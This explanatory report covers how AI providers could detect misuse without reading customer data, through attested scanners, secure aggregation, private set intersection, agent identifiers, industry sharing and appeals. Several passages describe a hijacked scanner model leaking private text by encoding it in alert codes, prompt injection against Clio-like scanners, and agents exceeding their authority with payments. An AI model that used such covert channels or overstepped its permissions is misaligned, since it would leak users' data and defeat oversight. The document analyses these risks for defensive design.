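Attestation can also protect stored records. In the usual setup for customer-controlled keys, whoever runs the scanning program could replace it with one that copies everything. To prevent this, the key service can require a hardware report of the program's fingerprint before releasing a key. The replacement's fingerprint won't match, so it won't get the key.

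The public log makes it hard for a provider to hide a second version of the scanner, though it doesn't prevent the provider from creating one. A provider could write a scanner that copies one customer's records, but its fingerprint would have to be in the log to pass the check. Outside researchers would then see an entry that matched no published program.

### What the scanner can send out

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is well designed. A scanner that emailed every conversation to the provider could have a valid fingerprint. Customers, or auditors they trust, therefore need to examine the code and find every way data can leave.

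The scanner could run in the same environment as the language model, or in a separate one if the model's environment checked the scanner's fingerprint before passing on the text. Either way, the scanner would output only a short alert. OpenAI's existing rule that it sees only an alert's category and severity would suit this design.

A malicious scanner could leak private text through even short alerts by using them as a code. Suppose it can send one of 64 possible alerts, or none, after each scan. Each alert carries about 6 bits of information, and a letter needs only 5, so four alerts could spell "Hale". With a scan every 15 minutes, it could send about 115 letters a day. If the environment allowed only one alert a day, the scanner could send little more than one letter.

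Including the flagged conversation's ID could let the scanner leak more information. If it can flag any of the clinic's 440 monthly tasks, each ID can carry almost 9 more bits. Sending the IDs only to the customer is therefore safer, because the customer already has the conversations.

An honest provider wouldn't build such a code, but an attacker might hijack its scanner. If the scanner is a language model, a user can hide instructions for it in a prompt, much as Annamalai and colleagues did with their copy of Clio. A fixed list of permitted alerts limits the damage. The environment also has to control less obvious ways for data to leak, such as error logs, crash reports and the timing of replies. It should block access to outside websites, which would have prevented a scanner like MiniMax's from opening links.

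Publishing the whole scanner would help attackers, who could test their prompts against it until one got through. As a compromise, the provider could publish a small program that controls all input and output, and run a secret detection model inside it. Customers could then verify that the secret model has no network connection and can output only a category and a severity. The log could include the model's fingerprint so that the provider couldn't replace it unnoticed. But customers still couldn't verify what the model flagged, which could include trade union organising as well as bomb-making.

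### WhatsApp's sealed environment

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses trusted execution environments on a large scale. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers can't read them, but AI features such as message summaries usually need a server to process the readable text. If a user opts in, the app sends the messages to trusted execution environments that run on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The system doesn't look for misuse, but a safety scanner would need to protect users' data from the company that runs it in the same way.

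The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four flaws that would have let an attacker get around attestation:

| What the attestation check missed | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that the system loaded after the processor took the fingerprint | An insider at Meta could have used a setting to load extra code, for example to copy every message | Strict rules on what the settings may contain |
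| Tables describing the machine's hardware | Software controlling the server could have invented a device with access to the protected memory | A custom startup program that checks the tables, so that tampering changes the fingerprint |
| Proof of the firmware version | An attacker could have used old firmware with known flaws and claimed it was up to date | A check against AMD's signed certificate, with a minimum version |
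| A fresh random number from the user's app | An attacker could have run a fake server with an old report | A random number from the current connection in every report |

The missing random number would have made a brief break-in much more serious. Normally, someone who steals the keys to one connection can read only that connection. Without the random number, the thief could have kept the stolen keys and the matching report, set up a server anywhere, and shown the same report to every user who connected.

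In all four cases, the app would have accepted the report as valid, so a valid report from an unaudited system is weak evidence of privacy.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits concludes that the flaws came from how Meta built the system rather than from the idea of trusted execution environments, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It also thinks Meta could have caught many of the flaws by testing what happens when a component misbehaves.

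An audit is most useful if outsiders can build the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, they can't confirm that the server runs the code the auditors read. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult. Each update adds work because it has a new fingerprint and may contain new flaws.

WhatsApp's users also depend on Meta to verify the report, because Meta writes the app that does it. Researchers can examine the app, but few users could. A bookkeeping company that uses a model through an API could write its own verification software or get it from someone else, so it wouldn't have to trust the AI provider for this step.

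### OpenAI's test and Google's statistics

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference. The product processes prompts and responses in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers taking part, the price or a launch date. Without the design, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has avoided the mistakes that Trail of Bits found in Meta's system.

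It is also unclear how Private Inference will work with OpenAI's safety scanner. Private Safety Processing is a separate part of the same business offering, and OpenAI began rolling it out to a small group of companies in September. Reports on the November test describe sealed hardware for the language model but don't mention any for the scanner. If the scanner ran on ordinary computers, the text would have to leave the sealed environment for every scan, and customers would have to trust OpenAI's staff not to look at it.

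Sealing the model also doesn't protect what the clinic's agent sends to the bank and the e-mail host. If the agent runs its matching script on an ordinary server, that server's operator can read the invoices too.

Google has used trusted execution environments to produce statistics instead of alerts. In 2025, it introduced a system for what it calls provably private insights and used it to study Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in a trusted execution environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A language model inside the environment answers a question about each transcript, such as its topic. Another program adds up the answers and applies differential privacy before releasing the totals.

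Because a sealed program adds the noise, Google can get a more accurate count than randomised response would give, without its staff seeing anyone's true answer.

Google can also change the question without weakening the guarantee. Even if somebody wrote a question to find out whether Hale had mentioned an HIV test, the system would publish only a noisy total, which would reveal very little about Hale.

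But a scanner that reports individual accounts can't add this noise to its alerts, because the noise would hide the harmful accounts too. Customers' privacy therefore depends on the short list of permitted alerts and on the code that enforces it.

### Attacks on the hardware

These systems all rely on the chip to keep other software out, and researchers have found several ways around that protection. Other programs on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers have also extracted encryption keys from older versions of AMD's firmware. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, so the customer's software has to check the firmware version.

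Physical attacks are harder to fix. Someone who can open the server may be able to place a device between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted data passing between them. On some chips, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so the attacker can see when a value repeats and may be able to work out secret keys. An attacker who obtains the key that signs attestation reports could produce a valid report for any program on any computer.

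Trail of Bits warns that AMD's technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. This is a serious limitation because the technology is supposed to keep out the company that operates the server, and that company has the easiest physical access to it.

Meta responded by limiting which processors its system trusts, and it publishes the identities of authorised machines in outside logs. If the app accepts only those machines, an attacker can't impersonate Meta's servers by buying the same kind of chip and extracting its key at home. The attacker would have to tamper with a machine in one of Meta's data centres.

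Meta's own technicians could still do that, perhaps under orders from a government. But it would take far more effort than opening a file, and more people would probably know about it. Few people would make that effort for a clinic's invoices, but a bank or drug company with more valuable secrets could ask for servers run by a separate company, so that the AI provider's staff would have no physical access.

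## How could companies detect harm together without pooling user data?

Preventing a provider's staff from reading the text doesn't help detect an attacker who uses several providers. A thief could have one company's model collect bank details from the clinic's files, have another company's model write letters in the clinic's name, and then send the letters through an ordinary e-mail host. The first company sees what looks like bookkeeping, the second sees business letters, and the e-mail host sees neither the files nor the prompts.

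In the earlier example of a careful attacker, a monitor that linked 200 requests had a 70% chance of raising the alarm. If the attacker sends 50 of those requests to each of four providers, the chance that at least one of them raises the alarm falls to about 20%.

Cryptography lets companies compute a joint total, or find the entries their lists have in common, without pooling their logs. Pooling would create a single store of private conversations that thieves could attack and courts could demand. Even if sealed hardware kept staff out, every user's privacy would depend on that one system.

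### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets servers compute a total without any one of them seeing the individual values. Suppose three AI providers want to know how many of them have encountered a new trick for hijacking bookkeeping agents, but none wants to admit to it. Each provider's value is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Two separate organisations each run a server to add the values.

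Each provider splits its value into two shares. It picks the first at random from 0 to 99, then chooses the second so that the two add up to its value modulo 100 (the remainder after dividing by 100).

| | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 1 | 37 | 64 | 101, which leaves 1 |
| Second provider | 0 | 82 | 18 | 100, which leaves 0 |
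| Third provider | 1 | 5 | 96 | 101, which leaves 1 |
| Total modulo 100 | 2 | 24 | 78 | 102, which leaves 2 |

Server A adds up its column and reports a total of 24. Server B does the same and reports 78. Combined, the two totals give 2, the number of providers that have seen the trick.

Neither server saw any provider's value. Server A received 37 from the first provider, but it would have been just as likely to receive 37 if the value had been 0. Server B would then have received 63. Server A's share contains no information about the value, so a faster computer wouldn't help server A find it.

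The total can still reveal what individual providers reported. The second provider knows that it reported 0, so it can infer from a total of 2 that both of the others reported 1. With hundreds of reporters, the same total would reveal much less about each.

Companies could use the same method to add up larger counts. Suppose four companies each flag about 400 accounts in a normal week, with a standard deviation of 20, and a campaign adds 40 accounts at each. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, each company has about a 4% chance of detecting the campaign, and the chance that at least one does is 16%. If the companies' weekly fluctuations are independent, the combined count is normally about 1,600 with a standard deviation of 40, and the campaign's 160 accounts would set off an alarm with the same false alarm rate 61% of the time. The total can't show which accounts belong to the campaign,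 but an alarm would give all four companies a reason to look for them.

### Colluding servers and false reports

If the two servers collude, they can add 37 and 64 and learn the first provider's answer. Having separate organisations run the servers makes this less likely, but they may still share a supplier. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a proposed internet standard for secure aggregation with two servers, warns that if both servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can reconstruct the values. AI companies would have to take particular care over this, since many rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

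The protocol keeps values private as long as at least one server follows the rules, but the total is correct only if both do. If server B announces 79 instead of 78, the published total becomes 3, and no one can detect the change from the numbers.

A provider could also lie by sending shares that add up to 50, which would ruin the total. The protocol therefore requires each provider to prove that its value is within the permitted range, and the servers check the proof together without seeing the value. For a yes-or-no question, the proof can use the fact that *x* × *x* = *x* only when *x* is 0 or 1. Real systems use a large prime number as the modulus, partly because this rule fails modulo 100. For example, 25 × 25 is 625, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 100, so a false value of 25 would pass.

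Such proofs can't detect a false value within the accepted range. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. The servers would reject a height of 400 cm but accept many invented heights within that range. Similarly, a provider embarrassed about a security hole could report 0.

Fake reports can also expose honest reporters, much as 49 fake conversations could expose one patient in a Clio cluster. In one mode of the protocol, a dishonest server could expose a client by filling a batch with only that client's reports. The draft suggests checking reporters' identities, removing details that show who sent each report, or adding noise for differential privacy. Checking identities should be easy with a dozen AI companies but much harder with millions of anonymous devices.

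The Distributed Aggregation Protocol isn't yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, posted draft 20 in October 2026. Its working group originally planned to submit the protocol for publication in December 2023. The group has reached consensus but still has to revise the text and resolve some issues. Apple and Google successfully used an earlier secure aggregation protocol on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic to collect statistics from exposure-notification apps. No AI company appears to have announced using secure aggregation to detect misuse.

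### Finding the entries on both lists

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Two AI providers could use it to compare the e-mail addresses, payment cards or stolen credentials linked to accounts they have banned.

This kind of match connected the two investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Regular private comparisons might have connected the investigations sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its agents' files earlier.

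The companies can't safely do this by swapping hashes, which are fixed codes computed from each entry. A company could recover the telephone numbers behind another company's hashes by hashing every possible number and looking for matches. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics chip can hash them all within minutes, so the difficulty of reversing a hash directly doesn't protect them.

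One solution is for each company to lock the entries with a secret number. The software turns each entry into a number, and each company raises it to the power of its own secret. The order doesn't matter, because (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*. In this small example, company A's secret is 3, company B's is 5, and all the arithmetic is modulo 23:

| Entry | Number for the entry | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
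|---|---|---|---|
| Card P, on A's list | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Card Q, on A's list | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Card P, on B's list | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Card R, on B's list | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Company A sends 18 and 16, and company B sends 12 and 2. Each applies its own secret to the numbers it receives and returns the results. Only 3 appears on both finished lists, so the companies know they share card P. Company A has seen locked versions of card R but can't recognise it. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that nobody can find the secrets by trying every possibility.

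A dishonest company can get around this by adding guesses to its list. If it wanted to know whether a rival had banned Hale, it could enter Hale's e-mail address and look for a match. The companies could limit the length of the lists, require evidence for each entry, or reveal only the number of matches. All of these help, but the last would not give investigators a name.

The basic method also finds only exact matches, so it misses a criminal who uses a new card and a new address with each provider. Comparing network addresses would catch more of these criminals, but would also match innocent people on the same network.

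If four providers find a card in common, they could use secure aggregation to add up the suspicion scores of the card's users and learn only whether the total passes a threshold. This would count the attacker's 200 requests together again and bring the detection rate back up to 70%. This is a better use of a shared list than automatic bans, because one provider's mistake wouldn't be enough to remove the account everywhere.

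The method in the example depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard to solve. On 2 December, US security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, and the warning doesn't show that private set intersection is at risk. But companies should choose a version of it they can replace.

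Random shares don't have this weakness, although the encryption that protects them in transit might. In the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, one server receives both shares, with the second encrypted for the other server. If that encryption failed, the first server could read every value by itself.

### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

A single match may be an accident, so a system can be designed to disclose nothing until an account has reached a set number of them. Apple announced the best-known design of this kind in August 2021. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that iPhone users were uploading to iCloud, Apple's online storage. As Apple explained in its technical summary, *CSAM Detection* (2021), the system would have worked like this:

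1. Child-safety organisations supply fingerprints of known images. Apple stores the list on every iPhone in a form that the phone's owner can't read.
2. Before uploading a photograph, the phone computes its fingerprint, which is meant to stay the same if somebody resizes or recompresses the picture.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted voucher to the photograph. Apple can open the voucher's outer layer only if the fingerprint is on the list. The phone itself doesn't learn whether there was a match.
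4. Each matching voucher gives Apple one share of a key that belongs to the account. Apple planned to require about 30 shares.
5. With enough shares, Apple can rebuild the key and see small versions of the matching photographs, but not of any others. An employee checks them before Apple closes the account and reports it.

Suppose the threshold is two and the key is 42. To hide the key, the phone uses a straight line that starts at height 42 and rises by 7 at each step, so the shares are the points (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). A line through one point can start at any height, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Two points fix the line, so anyone who has two shares can trace it back to 42. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to fix. Phones would also have sent occasional dummy vouchers to keep Apple from counting the matches of an account below the threshold.

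The threshold protects well against accidental matches. If one innocent photograph in a million matches by chance, someone with 100,000 photographs has about a 10% chance of at least one match but practically no chance of 30, as long as the matches are independent. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. But an offender with 29 known images stays hidden, as does anyone with only new images.

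Critics showed that people could cause false matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprint program from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. In principle, somebody could send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures that would trigger the system. Apple replied that it would run a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers and that a person would look at the pictures.

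The more serious objection was that phone owners couldn't see what was on the list, and a government could demand that Apple add political posters to it. Apple promised to refuse such demands, and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that such promises were not enough, because a system that can scan private files on people's devices for one kind of material can be made to scan for other kinds. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 Apple itself argued that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

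A shared list of forbidden prompts or suspicious accounts would raise the same question of who decides what goes on it. The complaint about scanning people's own devices is weaker for AI companies that already process the text on their servers, but it would apply fully to agents that run on the user's computer. A threshold number of matches would also be less reliable for agents than for photographs, because a security tester's agent might use known attack tools every day and quickly accumulate matches without doing any harm.

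### Identifiers and logs for agents

Companies can compare what they know about an agent only if they can tell that they have dealt with the same one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would show a bank or website that it is dealing with an AI agent and could also show which one. The paper combines these with real-time monitoring and activity logs that investigators could consult after an incident. For agents that people run themselves, it suggests that companies that rent out computers or provide tools could help apply the same measures.

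If the clinic's agent paid Hale a refund without permission, the bank would currently see only a payment made with the clinic's credential. With an identifier, the bank would know an agent had made the payment. It could pass the identifier to the bookkeeping company, which could find the right log. The bank wouldn't need to see the log, and the bookkeeping company would learn only about a payment its own agent had made.

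However, an identifier that never changes would let the bank, the e-mail host and every other service combine their records of the clinic. The issuer could instead give the agent a different pseudonym for each service and keep the key that links them. The services would then need the issuer's help to connect activity from the same campaign, and users would have to trust the issuer not to link the pseudonyms without a good reason.

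Later proposals add more information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests identifying each running instance of a system and attaching facts such as its incident history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to tie an agent to a person or company responsible for it. A small part of this already exists. OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, so a website can confirm which product sent them, but the signature doesn't identify the user.

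Identifiers should work best for agents that overreach, since their users have no reason to hide the identifiers. An attacker can run a model without an identifier or steal someone else's, as the hacktivist did with API keys. Websites could turn away agents that have no identifier, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look like a person.

### Pooling incidents and counts

Companies could also share accounts of what went wrong. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group connected with the chip maker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would let companies share AI incidents and near misses confidentially (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A description of a near miss can often leave out the user. For example, "An agent found an unused permission to make payments and tried it"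 would warn other companies without mentioning the clinic or Hale.

HOL's *Aggregate security telemetry* sets out detailed rules for publishing counts. HOL Guard, a security product for people who use AI tools, will publish a number only if it covers at least 10 observations from at least 10 contributors. The second condition matters for agents because a clinic with 440 tasks a month could meet the first by itself.

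HOL also requires complementary suppression. Suppose a table lists 40 incidents, of which 25 involved stolen passwords, 12 involved malicious files and 3 involved unauthorised payments. Hiding the 3 is useless if the total and the other numbers remain, because readers can subtract: 40 − 25 − 12 = 3. The publisher has to hide the 12 as well, so readers know only that the two hidden numbers add up to 15.

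These rules are sensible but leave gaps. Fake accounts could count towards the minimum of 10 contributors. Also, if one report covers 10 contributors and the next covers the same 10 plus a newcomer, subtracting the first total from the second reveals the newcomer's contribution. Differential privacy would limit both risks, but HOL has only evaluated it, not adopted it.

HOL collects data only from users who opt in, and it forbids any claim that the results describe all AI users. Attackers are unlikely to volunteer, so the counts would mostly show harm to contributors. There are no counts yet, because HOL has not completed the legal review it requires before publishing.

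### What AI companies share today

The main exchange already operating between AI companies is much less technical. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members of this industry body signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring.

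The agreement is deliberately narrow, and many of the harms that worry an ordinary business seem to fall outside it:

| What one company discovers | Does it appear to fit the agreement? |
|---|---|
| A prompt that gets past several models' safeguards | Yes, as a weakness |
| A group that reaches models with stolen API keys | Yes, as a threat |
| A model that can break into company networks without help | Yes, as a dangerous capability |
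| A thief using the clinic's agent to copy bank details | Perhaps, if using the manager's password counts as unauthorised access to a model |
| A clinic manager inventing invoices for an insurer | Apparently not |

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) and safety protocols. Jailbreak collections can be useful to every provider without identifying anyone, so they are a sensible place to start. Information about "potential threat actors", which the agreement also allows members to share, is more likely to involve accounts and names.

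The results are hard to judge from outside. The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't give examples of attacks stopped or say how many items members have shared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. The Forum's two documents from 2026 mention legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, but neither mentions secure aggregation or private set intersection, so members probably rely mainly on contracts and restricted access.

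One reported use of the Forum comes closer to joint detection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information through it to detect competitors, especially in China, that train imitations on their models' output, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while the other two declined to comment. The companies' commercial interest in stopping this copying may explain why they cooperate. A competitor that spreads its questions over many accounts at several providers poses much the same detection problem as the thief at the clinic, so a system built for one could help with the other.

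Competition law limits even this exchange. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the companies aren't sure how much they may legally share and want clearer rules from the US government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing and analysing such information. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear that doing so will bring penalties or lawsuits.

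Cryptography could ease some of these worries, since a company that reveals only a total or a matching card tells its rivals little about its business. It wouldn't settle what companies are allowed to do with a match. If two companies find the same card on their lists and both ban its owner, that person loses access to both services, perhaps because of a single false alarm passed from one company to the other.

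## What happens when an alert is wrong, or when the customer is the culprit?

If a provider cut off accounts after a single alert, most of the people who lost access would be innocent, because even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor would flag 90 harmful accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be right.

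The monitor is still useful. An account picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and an alert raises that to about 1 in 12. But 1 in 12 is poor grounds for a ban. Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| What changes | Alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,090 | 8% |
| The detection rate rises from 90% to 100% | 1,100 | 9% |
| The false alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 190 | 47% |
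| Only 10 accounts are harmful, instead of 100 | 1,009 | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching every culprit. The last row applies to providers that vet their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, offer zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers they consider eligible. If vetting keeps out 90 of the 100 attackers, attacks will be far less common, but more than 99% of the remaining alerts will be false.

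### Why somebody has to look

Suppose a reviewer reads the flagged conversations, confirms 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would then confirm about 86 harmful accounts and 20 harmless ones, so 81% of the confirmed alerts would be right. At 20 minutes per alert, the work would take one person about nine weeks.

A second program could do some of this reading, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. A person can also check information outside the text. If the clinic's agent copies the whole patient list, they can call the clinic to ask whether it is moving to new software.

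Anthropic acknowledges that people are still useful for separating real misuse from false alarms, even as automated review improves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* similarly says that people review flagged activity because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

OpenAI's staff can't see that context under Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's staff can't see it under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already employs people for this, but a small bookkeeping company may have only one person to do it, who also runs its computers.

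The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that this kind of detection is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying the results. He also warned that Private Safety Processing doesn't give companies a forensic record. If the bookkeeping company had to prove to an insurer what the clinic's agent did, it would need its own logs.

### When the customer is the attacker

Review by the customer works well if the customer wants to stop the harm. For an alert about the clinic's agent, that depends on who is responsible:

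| Who is responsible | Would the bookkeeping company want to stop it? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the office manager's password | Yes | It may be hard to tell the thief from the manager |
| A dishonest employee of the bookkeeping company | Usually | The employee may be able to see the alert |
| The agent itself, acting beyond its authority | Yes | The company may keep quiet about a fault in its own product |
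| The clinic's manager, inventing invoices | Perhaps | The clinic is a paying customer |
| The bookkeeping company's owners | No | The alert warns the attackers |

The most serious case is a customer that is itself the attacker. Suppose a criminal group sets up a software company, passes the provider's vetting and uses agents to break into other businesses. An alert to the company's security team would go to the criminals themselves. They could reply that they were testing a client's defences with permission, which is what the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude. They would also learn from the alert which activity had been flagged, and could change their methods.

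Banks have a similar problem with money laundering. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious. EFS instead sends the alert to the customer, and on Anthropic's own platform the customer then has seven days to respond.

A customer's denial is almost worthless as evidence because guilty and innocent customers usually give the same answer. Suppose 99% of wrongly flagged customers say the alert was false, and 95% of attackers do too. In the example above, a denial would then lower the probability that the customer is harmful only from 8.3% to 8.0%.

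OpenAI lets customers choose whether to share evidence, and a guilty customer is unlikely to share it. Anthropic expects a report on each case but doesn't say in its announcement what happens if the report is late or unconvincing.

One solution is to have a third party read the evidence. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, documentation from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, that predates the EFS beta, describes such an arrangement for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS stores all traffic to these models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic. A criminal customer couldn't clear itself under this system, although honest customers would have to trust AWS's reviewers.

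Customers eligible for EFS are exempt from this storage until the end of 2026. Anthropic describes fully automated review as a separate option that customers can turn on, so in principle a company could control its storage and still allow an outside reviewer. A provider could require such a reviewer for new customers with no track record.

### Acting on a category and a severity

Even without the text, a provider isn't helpless. OpenAI says it can use the alert's limited signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary. It has three main options:

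- It can restrict the account, for example by blocking the agent from running code while letting it match invoices.
- It can suspend the account, which stops the harm but also stops any legitimate work.
- It can ask the customer for evidence.

AWS may e-mail the account holder to ask how they use the service, and may suspend a customer who breaks its terms or doesn't answer.

The right choice depends on how much damage a mistake would do. In the opening example, 8% of alerts are correct, so each correct alert comes with about 11 false ones. Suspending every flagged account is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful account prevents more than 11 times the damage that suspending a harmless one causes. That's plausible for an attempt to make a biological weapon but unlikely for advertising spam. If a restriction prevented the same damage as a suspension but did a tenth of the harm to innocent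 customers, the threshold would fall from 11 times the damage of a wrongful suspension to about 1.1 times.

An alert's category and severity help with this decision because they indicate how much damage is at stake. They're much less useful for judging whether the alert is correct. A second alert about the same account helps with that only if it has a different cause, since a security tester's work might set off the same false alarm every day.

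Requests for evidence work better if the provider can check the evidence independently. If a customer claims to be testing a hospital's defences, the provider could ask for the contract and confirm it with the hospital. If the customer offers the flagged conversation, the provider needs to know it's the real one. The system could hash each record when storing it and give the provider a copy of the hash. If the customer later substituted a harmless conversation, its hash wouldn't match. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

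A culprit who controls the storage might also delete the records or withdraw the scanner's permission to use the keys. The provider could treat missing records as suspicious, though honest customers sometimes misconfigure their storage.

### How a wrongly flagged customer can appeal

A mistaken suspension can halt a business. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reinstates Belo After 15-Hour Claude Lockout Flagged as False Positive*, Anthropic suspended the financial technology company Belo after automated systems flagged its activity. More than 60 employee accounts lost access to Claude, including past conversations and connections to other software.

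Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, said the only way to appeal was through a Google Form and that Anthropic hadn't named the rule Belo had supposedly broken. Anthropic restored access about 15 hours later. Much of this account comes from Molina, but it shows why a company needs to know what it is accused of when it appeals. Without that information, it can only deny wrongdoing, which a guilty company would also do.

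Under its general policy, OpenAI may tell users the reasons for a decision. Users can appeal through a form and supply more information, and OpenAI reverses the decision if the appeal succeeds. Under Private Safety Processing, customers may share content to support an appeal.

An innocent customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to clear its name. A law firm might be unable to show OpenAI a privileged document even if it would prove the alert wrong. An independent reviewer could read the document under a duty of confidentiality and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified. The clinic would be in an even weaker position. It has no account with the model provider, so it would have to persuade the bookkeeping company to appeal.

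Anthropic publishes figures for bans and appeals across its services. The table compares Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) with Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |
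| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

Successful appeals became much more common, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them. The share of bans overturned is also a poor guide to how many were wrong, because operators of fake accounts seldom have a good reason to appeal and some innocent users may move to another provider instead of appealing. None of these figures is a false alarm rate, which is the share of all harmless accounts that Anthropic flagged.

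### Legal duties to delete, keep and report

Some laws push providers to keep less data, while others require them to keep or disclose more. Under the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A provider that stores every conversation for 30 days to catch a few attackers therefore has to justify both how much it keeps and for how long. Moving the records to the customer's storage doesn't remove this duty, because they still contain details such as Hale's HIV test.

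The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to automatically record events that help identify risks. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties haven't taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

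The clinic's bookkeeping agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would. The screening agent's owner couldn't rely on the 30-day store in EFS to meet the six-month minimum and would need a separate log. That log could leave out most of the conversation if the recorded events were enough to trace a fault.

US law on child sexual abuse material affects design more directly. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for a year. Providers don't have to search for such material, but many do. This is why OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review even under zero data retention (ZDR).

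Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against hashes of known material, and 13% from a classifier that detects new material. A match with a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. AWS, which may also store and review flagged images, warns customers that the law may require them to take further action.

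Courts can order companies to keep data they would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including conversations that users had deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that OpenAI said zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

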